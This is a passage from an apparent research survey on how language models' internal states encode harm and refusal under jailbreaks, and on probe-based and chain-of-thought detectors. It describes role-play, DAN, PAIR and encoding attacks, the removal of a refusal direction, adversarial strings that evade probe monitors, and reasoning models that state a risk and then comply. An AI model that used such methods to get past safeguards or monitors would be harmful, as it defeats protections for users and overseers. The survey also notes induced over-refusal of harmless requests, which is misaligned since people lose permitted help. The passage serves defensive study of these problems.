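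Here h is the hidden state, and w · h is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose h has only two, 2 and −1, their weights are 1.5 and 1, and the constant is −0.5. The sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5, or 1.5, and the score is 0.82. Training a probe does not change the language model, so the model's answers stay the same.

A simpler method, which needs no search, is to subtract the average hidden state of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful prompts. The difference is a direction, and a prompt's reading is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. For example, if the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number affects the reading. A prompt at (2.5, 4) has a reading of 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average's reading of 3 than to the harmless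 average's reading of 1.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and took the hidden states from the formatting tokens that a chat system adds between the user's request and the answer. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal. They then removed it from the model's hidden states at every layer and token:

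h′ = h − (r · h) r

Here r is the direction scaled to length 1. In the two-number example, removing the direction turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the removal and largely stopped refusing after it. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

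This became known as the refusal direction, but the method Arditi and colleagues used to find it doesn't establish what it represents. Their models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could track either the harm in the request or the refusal that follows.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. These requests had no jailbreak wrappers. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting tokens that follow the request. They chose these positions because deleting the formatting tokens makes a model refuse far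 fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden states of accepted harmful requests were closer to those of refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful at one token and as acceptable a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

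Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model differently. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but it also casts doubt on the name "refusal direction", because a model that answers "No" has answered the question. When a reader pointed this out, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words of refusal. If so, a low reading on the refusal direction may mean little more than that words such as "Sorry" are unlikely to come next, which is close to what the compliance-refusal margin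 measures.

Separating the two readings lets us define conflict as a high harm reading combined with a low refusal reading. In the librarian example, the hidden state at the end of the request might resemble those of other harmful requests, while the hidden state just before the answer resembles those of requests the model accepts. Conflict can occur without harmful compliance, because the model might still tell a story that leaves out the chapter. Evidence about harmful compliance therefore has to come from answers that someone has judged.

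Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts had low refusal readings overall, but some types kept high harm readings. They used the harm reading to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it recognized 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Retraining models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harm reading.

### Where the two readings diverge

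The experiments in *HARC* also use successful jailbreaks. Of the three attacks, only DAN, which gives the model a persona with no rules, produced conflict in the sense defined here. PAIR was unusual because the model complied despite an active refusal reading, which suggests that this reading does not determine whether a model will refuse.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. A probe in the middle of the network may therefore mix harm with refusal, which would make conflict between the two hard to detect. The comparison of the three attacks comes from layer 27, within the range where the directions diverged most.

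*HARC* then measures both readings during the answer, using new directions computed from the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. Under DAN and PAIR, both readings rose strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer, even though PAIR had hidden the harm in the prompt. They rose less under CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task and had weakened both readings in the prompt. These readings come from the token where they peaked for each type of attack, so they don't show whether the signal lasts. By then the model is also processing its own harmful text, which may be easier to recognize than the disguised request.

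*HARC* tries to make the model refuse when it registers harm by training both directions to activate together on harmful inputs. This reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary training on the same requests and refusals reduced it to 15.7% and 25.7%, respectively. After ordinary training, the Llama model also refused 23.9% of the harmless but harmful-sounding questions in XSTest, compared with 3.5% after the new method.

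Reconnecting harm to refusal therefore seems to help, but only if the model registers the harm. CodeAttack's success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Someone who can retrain the model can also undo the repair with about 160 harmful examples.

### What role-play changes

A role-play wrapper might lower the refusal reading because it disguises the harm or merely because it adds a lot of text. To control for the wrapper, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic and format, and put both into the same role-play. The four wrappers framed requests as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical research. Across four models and two benchmarks, role-play reduced refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

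They then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived inside the network:

share retained = (d · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the average difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests without the wrapper, and d is the same difference with the wrapper. A share of 1 means the wrapper left the difference intact along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. If r is (2, 0) and d is (1.5, 1), the share is 3/4, or 0.75.

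The table shows the shares in the late layers of the three models that refused enough role-play prompts to allow a comparison. Each model refused all of its requests when they had no wrapper.

| Effect of the role-play | Position | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Model stopped refusing | Request | 0.75–0.80 |
| Model stopped refusing | Start of the answer | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | Start of the answer | 0.26–0.30 |

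When role-play worked, the harm was still readable at the request but had almost disappeared by the time the answer began. Most of this loss also occurred when the model refused, so it can't all be part of what makes a jailbreak succeed. Some of it may be dilution, since the wrapper's closing instructions come between the request and the answer.

Hoffend (2025) raised a similar concern in a forum post about Llama 3.1 70B, listing unusual sentence structure and unpredictable text as other possible causes of a late drop in the harm signal. The matched requests rule out one version of this explanation, because the wrapper they share cannot by itself create a difference between them, though it can still shrink an existing one.

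"Stopped refusing" covers both answers that gave harmful help and answers that neither refused nor gave harmful help, although Chowdhury and colleagues counted harmful compliance separately in their other experiments. The share is also an average over many pairs, so a system could not compute it for a single prompt.

Those other experiments show that the start of the answer matters. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At the tokens just before Llama's answer, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three heads with the output those heads produced for the same prompt without the role-play's scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. A similar but broader edit, which shifted the whole hidden state, made the models refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse. Refusals of the harmless counterparts also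 rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

More than one part of the role-play contributes to its effect. Across the four models, adding the closing instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and then adding a persona raised it by another 12.4 points. So a detector that looks only for personas would miss much of what makes these attacks work.

### Probes as jailbreak detectors

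If harm can still be detected somewhere in the network, a system could check for it before the model answers. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built such a system, Sentinel, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at each layer, selected a few layers whose networks made different mistakes, and trained a final classifier on those layers together. They tested it on open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

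The training data is unusual for a study of jailbreaks. The harmful class was 1,000 descriptions of sexual images, and the harmless class was 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. A language model wrote the harmless descriptions to match the structure of the harmful ones. Few of the descriptions are requests that a chatbot would have to refuse, so the probes learned to recognize a kind of content rather than a decision about whether to help.

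The table compares Sentinel with other detectors on four datasets and separately on Labelled, the most varied of the four, which combines tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. Ranges cover the six models for which Liu and colleagues report this comparison.

| Detector | Average accuracy | Accuracy on Labelled | AUROC on Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 90.5–93.7% | 83.7–84.5% | 0.601–0.783 |
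| The model's own judgment when asked | 64.7–81.5% | 74.3–87.1% | 0.672–0.855 |
| Classifier for sexual text | 82.4% | 83.7% | 0.843 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% | 37.9% | 0.606 |

Sentinel had the best average, but much or most of the material in three of the four datasets resembles its training data. On Labelled, it was about as accurate as an ordinary text classifier that doesn't use the model's internals, and its AUROC was lower.

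Sentinel's best evidence on jailbreaks comes from PIJ, a set of 5,000 prompts. Sentinel flagged 91.2% of them, while three earlier detectors that also use a model's internals, HiddenDetect, JBShield and GradSafe, flagged between 66.5% and 71.8%. Liu and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but they describe PIJ as consisting of jailbreaks, and a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100% on such a set.

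They also report that role-play and similar wrappers reduced refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. This fits the idea that wrappers affect refusal more than the harm reading. But the labels describe the prompts, not the answers, so the result doesn't show that the harm reading was high when the model complied. The probes also worked well from the first layer on, where vocabulary alone could explain much of the separation, as it could for the entropy trends that Nikolenko and colleagues measured.

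An attacker who knows the detector can weaken it. Liu and colleagues searched for strings that would lower the harm score when added to a harmful prompt. Against a single-layer probe, the search succeeded every time, in 13 steps on average. The full Sentinel, which uses several layers, was harder to attack, but the search still succeeded in up to 58% of cases within 500 steps, which is a high failure rate for a defense.

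Yigit and colleagues trained their probes on a target closer to uncertainty, a version of semantic entropy that also takes safety into account. The probes learned to predict each prompt's score from the hidden state before the model writes anything. On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. Labelling every prompt harmful would have given 58% accuracy. The probes needed about a hundredth of the computation of defenses that draw several samples.

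These are the strongest results of any probe discussed here, but they come from one small model and measure how well the probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe could do that well by recognizing harmful topics, even if it predicted the variation in the model's answers poorly.

### Why a probe at the last token misses jailbreaks

Many detectors learn from examples of jailbreaks, but *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a realistic test should leave jailbreak templates out of the training data. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) did this for the type of probe used in SafeSwitch, a two-stage safety system. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The system runs a second component, which steers the answer towards refusal, only if the probe detects harm.

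Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama and trained similar probes for Mistral and OLMo 3 using only plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda tested the probes on harmful requests that were not in the probes' training data, presented both plainly and inside jailbreak templates, and used XSTest to measure false alarms.

| Share flagged as harmful | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
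|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests but flag even more harmless ones. The probes caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the misses. Larger probes did not reliably help either. Using 16 times as many internal units raised the share of wrapped requests caught from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo.

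Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the prompts they had missed. In 35% to 55% of these prompts, depending on the model, a program could locate the original harmful request word for word. In every prompt where it could, the probe detected harm at some point within the request but not at the last token. On Llama, the average score fell from a peak of 0.998 within the request to 0.174 at the end. Plain harmful requests kept a high score until the end, averaging between 0.889 and 0.996.

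This looks like the pattern that Chowdhury and colleagues found, in which the signal of harm is visible at the request but much weaker where the answer begins. Doda tried the obvious remedy of taking the highest score at any token, which caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

That failure also weakens the finding about the missed requests. On Llama, harmless XSTest prompts had an average highest score of 0.998 and an average final score of 0.229, almost the same as the missed jailbreaks. A high score that falls by the last token is not evidence of harm by itself, because it may only reflect a word like "kill" in the prompt.

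He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in probes that monitor text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as it is written. When harmless text contained sensitive terms, a few high-scoring tokens often caused false alarms. Their training method requires several tokens to support the same conclusion.

Doda's alternative was to model the whole sequence of hidden states. The program compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved conditions, each of which tends to produce certain values. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is:

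score = [log P(sequence | harmful) − log P(sequence | harmless)] / T

If the two log-probabilities for a 50-token prompt are −4,000 and −4,025, the score is 25/50, or 0.5, which favors the harmful model. Doda set the threshold using the plain training prompts, not jailbreaks or XSTest.

| Model | Wrapped requests caught | Last-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
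| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 6.0% |

This is a large improvement on both kinds of error. But XSTest prompts don't use jailbreak templates, and Doda did not test harmless requests inside those templates, so the sequence model might be responding to the templates, which contribute most of the tokens in many jailbreaks. Prompt length correlated weakly to moderately with the score in most of the tests, so it may explain a small part of the result. Doda presents the method as a diagnosis rather than a finished detector.

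The experiment also stops before the model answers, so the model might have refused some of the jailbreaks that the probe missed and complied with some that the probe caught. The misses are failures to recognize a wrapped request, and only some can be cases of conflict.

### Do successful attacks have high harm readings?

A detector can recognize most harmful prompts and still miss the ones the model answers, which are the ones that matter. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* by generating answers and comparing successful attacks with failed ones. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, put each into one of five types of wrapper, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

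Luo and colleagues inserted a short learned sequence at a fixed place near the start of the prompt, so that a wrapper couldn't move the point being measured. They then measured how strongly 20 attention heads at the last token attended to this sequence. A classifier trained on a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts turned these measurements into the harm score. Luo and colleagues removed the sequence before the model wrote its answers.

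On Llama 3.1 8B, the wrappers raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 5% to 27%. They also lowered the score's AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, from 0.936 to 0.803. The score still separated the two fairly well, but among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded mostly scored lower than the 73 that failed. The AUROC for predicting success was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343).

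Such a filter mostly blocks attacks that would have failed anyway. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). With a threshold meant to flag 10%, it blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones. It still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have.

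Only 4 of the 27 successful attacks had harm scores above the 5% threshold, so by that standard at most 4 could count as cases of conflict. The rest scored much like harmless prompts. The most likely explanation is that the model usually refuses requests it registers as harmful, so the ones that succeed tend to be those it registered weakly. The same pattern appeared in requests without wrappers, although only five of those succeeded.

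Where the score is measured may also matter. Luo and colleagues read their score from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect refusal more than harm. A score read there may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse, even if it was trained on harm labels. It would then be low for successful attacks almost by definition. A score read at the request itself might have been higher. Kwon's attack, which left the request undisguised, produced equally high harm scores whether the model complied or refused.

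The reversal also appeared with other measures and attacks. Four other internal measures gave AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 on the same prompts. For attacks that optimize a prompt, the AUROC was 0.19 under GCG and 0.20 under AutoDAN, but close to chance under PAIR, at 0.48. On Mistral, which complied with most of the plain harmful requests, the score had almost no relation to success. No model or attack gave an AUROC reliably above 0.5.

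Using the same internal measurements, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on whether attacks had succeeded instead of on harm. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930 before the model had written anything. The AUROC was 0.875 on a type of wrapper left out of training and 0.725 on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection modelled on real users' jailbreaks. The labels are a weak point, because a second judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a model's internal state can reveal that it is about to comply.

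Some attacks may leave little sign of harm to detect. When Luo and colleagues encoded both harmful and harmless requests in base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, the harm score's AUROC fell to 0.51, close to chance. When they encoded only the harmful requests, encodings of this kind gave AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.89, because the score was detecting the encoding.

### Whose judgment a probe measures

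A probe's score is the output of a classifier that researchers trained on labels they chose. A score near 0.5 may reflect narrow training data, as in Kwon's test on a second set of requests, rather than uncertainty in the language model. Liu and colleagues claim that their probes find features associated with harmful prompts, but not that the model uses those features when it answers.

The steering experiments are better evidence that the model makes some judgment of its own. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, the model changed its answer about whether a request could cause harm, so the direction affects how the model treats a request. But a probe trained on other data may measure something different, and its score for a particular prompt may not match the model's own judgment.

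Another approach is to have the model judge its own answer in words. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes adding the phrase "Note that this is" to a partly written answer, which prompts the model to characterize what it has written. The paper reports that models keep some awareness of harm while they produce harmful text. Because the phrase invites a warning, the method also needs to be tested on harmless answers. Models that reason in writing can likewise mention a risk and then comply.

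A model can register a request as harmful and still comply without uncertainty, so a system that intervenes only when the model is uncertain would miss the clearest cases of this conflict. The system can intervene based on the harm reading alone. The refusal reading adds only an estimate of whether the model would refuse on its own, and intervening changes the outcome only when it would not.

*AISA* (2026) describes a defense that reads harm from 16 attention heads and, when the reading is high, raises the scores of refusal words at the start of the answer. On models with 7 billion parameters, its harm signal detected harm as well as GPT-5-mini did. Harmful prompts already made refusal words more likely in the unmodified models, so the defense strengthens an existing tendency that was too weak to decide the answer.

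## Hesitation in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can run to thousands of words. If a model is uncertain whether to comply, that uncertainty might appear explicitly in the text, where a person or a simple program could find it without access to the model's activations.

A reasoning model given the librarian's request might write "Wait, this novel is still in copyright", then argue that reading aloud to a patient does no harm, and finally recite the chapter. The passage would contain a hesitation word ("wait"), a stated concern about the request and a reversal from refusing to complying.

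Hesitation words are the easiest of these to count, but they are weak evidence of harm. *TrigReason* (2026) uses them in a system where a small reasoning model and a larger one work together. Its list of hesitation phrases comes from 960 attempts at competition mathematics problems. A larger model picked out the steps that showed hesitation, a program found frequent phrases in those steps, and the researchers kept the ones that consistently expressed hesitation. In mathematics, these phrases suggest the model is stuck. In a response to a harmful request, "wait" could equally introduce a worry about the law or a correction to a recipe. Research on jailbreaks has mostly examined stated concerns and reversals instead.

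### Concerns stated before a harmful answer

Models often comply after noting that a request is harmful. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. They used one language model to check whether the reasoning had identified a risk, and Llama Guard to check whether the answer was harmful. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the model had recognized the risk and then overridden its own judgment.

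In 57% to 59% of these cases, the model overrode the concern by reasoning that a warning or disclaimer would make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by assuming that the user was a student. The rest involved faulty logic, often in response to complicated instructions in the prompt.

Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found phrases of refusal or concern in about 80% of harmful responses, and claims of an educational purpose in about a third. The 80% figure is probably too high, because the list of phrases includes "illegal" and "unethical" but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!", which can appear in almost any long text. Harmful answers also followed longer reasoning, which gives such phrases more chances to occur.

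These percentages cover only harmful answers, so they can't show that a stated concern predicts a harmful answer. A model that refuses will usually explain why, so it may mention the risk just as often. A careful answer to a harmless question about household poisons might mention it too. Yang did not report how often the phrases appeared when attacks failed. A search based on the same list identified harmful responses among 1,440 labelled ones with a precision of only 60%, partly because models discuss legality and ethics while they reason.

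Stated concerns still have practical advantages as a signal. The model writes the reasoning anyway, so searching it for keywords takes almost no extra compute. A reviewer can see what the concern was and check it, for example by looking up whether the librarian's novel is in copyright. An entropy of 1.2 bits contains no claim to check. The text can also show whether the doubt is about the request or about wording, which token entropy mixes together. These advantages matter only if the text is a good predictor of what the model will do.

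### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave people and programs a harmful request with the model's reasoning and had them predict whether the final answer would be safe. They compared these predictions with those of a probe on the model's hidden states.

The table shows results for one benchmark with 500 tokens of reasoning. The F1 score combines the share of predicted safe answers that were safe with the share of all safe answers that the method found, and a perfect score is 100. The harmfulness classifier is the best of three versions, which each labelled the reasoning itself as harmful or not.

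| Reasoning model | Guessing | GPT-4.1 nano reading the text | Harmfulness classifier | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 7B | 27.0 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
| s1.1 14B | 14.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
| s1.1 32B | 44.8 | 51.6 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (Qwen 7B) | 22.7 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (Llama 8B) | 25.9 | 37.7 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

Predicting the outcome from the text worked clearly better than guessing, and the probe did better still. The probe's advantage is less secure on the two distilled models. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the best harmfulness classifier beat the probe slightly on one (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly on the other (61.1 against 54.2).

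Human readers also did worse than the probe. Seven graduate students in computer science judged 60 examples, and those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Their comments in later interviews suggested that they had relied on superficial cues, such as the length of the reasoning and transition words unrelated to safety. A count of hesitation words would rely on similar cues.

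Written hesitation is hard to use as a refusal signal because a model may state an objection and then comply. In one example, an s1.1 model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions. Chan and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what determines the answer. The models they tested had been trained further on mathematics and science without additional safety training, which may have weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing. The reasoning of a model trained to act on its stated concerns might be a better predictor of refusal.

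### When the outcome is settled

If the model has effectively decided before it starts reasoning, its written doubts may accompany that decision without influencing it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied when the outcome becomes fixed in four open models (Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4 Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B). They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, most of them chosen because models tend to refuse them. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

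The first test used a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, trained to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and between 0.90 and 0.97 on pooled harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the pooled prompts. The hidden state therefore already predicted the outcome well, even though the visible word revealed very little about it.

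Some of the probe's success may come from recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. The harmful prompts came from two datasets, and GPT-OSS complied with 23% of the prompts in one and 45% in the other, so a probe that could only tell the datasets apart would still do better than chance. Being able to predict an outcome also doesn't mean it is already settled. A teacher may know which students will pass an exam before they have worked out the answers.

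The second test comes closer to the question of timing. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each shortened version. If q is the share of the eight answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is the average of:

4q(1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree and 0.44 when one differs from the other seven. If each answer were a coin toss, the expected value would be 0.875. The average was below 0.2 for every model after 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further as more of the reasoning was included. An average of 0.2 would result, for example, if a little under half of the shortened versions had one dissenting answer and the rest had none.

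Ri and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning mostly continues in a direction set near the beginning. However, they seem to have made the model answer directly from the shortened reasoning, and if so, the measure can miss a switch between refusing and complying. A model that always refused when cut off at 20% and always complied when cut off at 60% would show no disagreement at either point. Comparing the refusal rates at the two points for the same chain of thought would detect the switch.

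They also compared answers with and without reasoning, sampling 32 of each per prompt. Reasoning changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts, but it didn't make any model better on both the harmful and harmless sets. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both, and GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. Yang likewise found that most jailbreaks succeeded more often with reasoning on. One automated attack succeeded against Qwen3 8B in 22.9% of attempts without reasoning and 40.2% with it.

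The timing is less clear in other models. Chan and colleagues needed about half of the reasoning to make reliable predictions on an s1.1 model. Their probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Guessing scored about 27 in their main test on this benchmark, so a signal was present from the start there too.

### Do reversals change the answer?

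A reversal seems to be the clearest sign of real deliberation. To find reversals, Ri and colleagues had three language models label every sentence of the reasoning on 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In a check, all three gave the same label to 64% of passages, so the labels are usable but far from exact. Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of the chains of thought switched between refusal and compliance at least once.

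For each turn in the reasoning, the researchers cut off the text just before and just after it, and sampled 100 final answers from each version. If 40 answers are refusals before a turn towards refusal and 75 are refusals after it, the turn has shifted the refusal rate by 35 percentage points in the expected direction. If the numbers are 97 and 96, the turn has made no real difference.

Most reversals were of the second kind. Between 71% and 92% had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the sampled answers already had the same outcome. In a typical case, a model would write "but this could be illegal" when nearly all of its possible answers would comply.

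The remaining reversals did affect the answer, and 87% to 98% of them moved it in the direction the text suggested. They were rare, averaging about one per five chains of thought for Olmo and one per eleven for GPT-OSS. Their wording doesn't distinguish them from the other reversals, so a monitor reading the text would have to treat them all the same way.

A reversal that doesn't affect the answer could still be a useful warning if reversals appeared more often before harmful answers than before refusals. Ri and colleagues report how often reversals occur for harmful and harmless prompts, but not how often they precede harmful answers and refusals, so their results leave this possibility open.

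### Where the refusal signal falls

Two other studies measured the model's internal tendency to refuse while it reasoned. One found a sudden drop at the start of the reasoning, and the other found one at the end.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with chat models from the same families. The chat models answer without reasoning first. The researchers extracted refusal directions from the chat models by switching off attention heads linked to refusal and recording how the hidden states changed. They measured how far each model's hidden states lay along these directions at every token. The measurements were partly similar while the models processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's measurement stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped sharply.

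The size of the effect is the change in the gap between the two models, divided by the average size of the four readings. Suppose the chat model's readings are 2.0 before the first generated token and 2.2 at that token, while the reasoning model's are 1.6 and 0.2. The gap grows from 0.4 to 2.0, the average reading is 1.5, and the effect is 1.6/1.5, or 107%. Over 100 harmful prompts, the effect averaged 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion one and 20% for the 7-billion one.

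The results for harmless prompts were less uniform. The reading stayed fairly stable in the 7-billion-parameter model but fell noticeably in the 8-billion-parameter model, which showed the largest effect. That model's reading had also fallen for harmful prompts, so a fall at this point is not by itself a sign of harmful compliance.

Wording may explain part of the fall. The reasoning nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused, and in one analysis these two words had almost all of the probability at the last layer. Zhao and colleagues suggested that their refusal directions might partly track words of refusal. If the refusal directions here do too, these openings alone would lower the readings.

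Still, the opening of the reasoning affects how often the model gives harmful answers. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the refusal direction at the first token had a similar effect.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the prompt and the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning with a fixed marker. Phi-4 and the Qwen3 reasoning model showed little or no drop.

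The drop seems to depend partly on a small group of attention heads. Removing the 3% of heads that most reduced the refusal score brought harmful answers below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, which suggests something in the reasoning contributes to the drop.

It is less clear what the high score during the reasoning means. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of plainly harmful requests and answers to ordinary chat questions, so its score may reflect how harmful a request is rather than refusal. The same may be true of the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

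Both findings describe a model that registers something about the harm but loses its tendency to refuse at a fixed piece of text, either the stock opening or the closing marker. They disagree about what happens in between, although both studies include the same two distilled models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues report refusal scores during the reasoning comparable to those of safer models, while Yang and colleagues place the main failure before the reasoning begins. The refusal signal could fall at the start, recover and fall again, but the studies used different measures, one averaged over all layers and the other taken from the last layer. Running both measures on the same responses would show whether the signal follows this pattern.

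Ri and colleagues found that eventual refusals and eventual compliance were easy to tell apart at the first token, harder in the middle and easier again at the end. We would expect this pattern if the signal fell at the end only in responses that went on to comply. In that case, the late fall would often have been predictable from the first token.

### Adding a safety check to the reasoning

If models rarely act on their doubts, a developer could try to make them do so. Yang started the reasoning with a statement that the model would first determine whether the request was safe and refuse if it was not. The automated attack's success rate on Qwen3 8B fell from 40.2% to zero.

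Mao and colleagues built a check into the training instead. In one version of their method, the original model writes a passage re-examining the point where its reasoning went wrong, and is then trained to produce that passage and a safe answer. For Qwen3 8B, the rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts fell from 38.8% to 8.0%, and the score on competition mathematics stayed at 77.5%. When training also covered the original flawed reasoning, the rate was 22.4%, which suggests that a model can learn to override its concerns even from examples that end in a refusal.

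Neither result shows that the model became better at judging requests, because the main tests did not include harmless requests that sound harmful. Ri and colleagues included such requests when they tested nine existing defenses. Three of these defenses change the reasoning as the model writes it. SafePath begins it with "Let's think about safety first." Another, PSR, pauses every 32 tokens to check the text for harm and discards the last passage if it finds any.

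The third, SafeRemind, uses token entropy as its trigger. When entropy suddenly falls well below its recent average, SafeRemind inserts "Wait, let me think again" and a question about whether the request involves harm. It therefore intervenes when the model becomes confident, on the theory that the decision is fixed at that point.

No defense reduced both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals on any of the four models. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly make models refuse more, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But a defense can worsen one error rate and still improve this ability. D-prime compares the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts to measure the ability separately from a model's overall tendency to refuse. The table shows the d-prime values implied by the published rates for SafeRemind.

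| Model | Harmful prompts answered | With SafeRemind | Harmless prompts refused | With SafeRemind | d-prime | With SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.9% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
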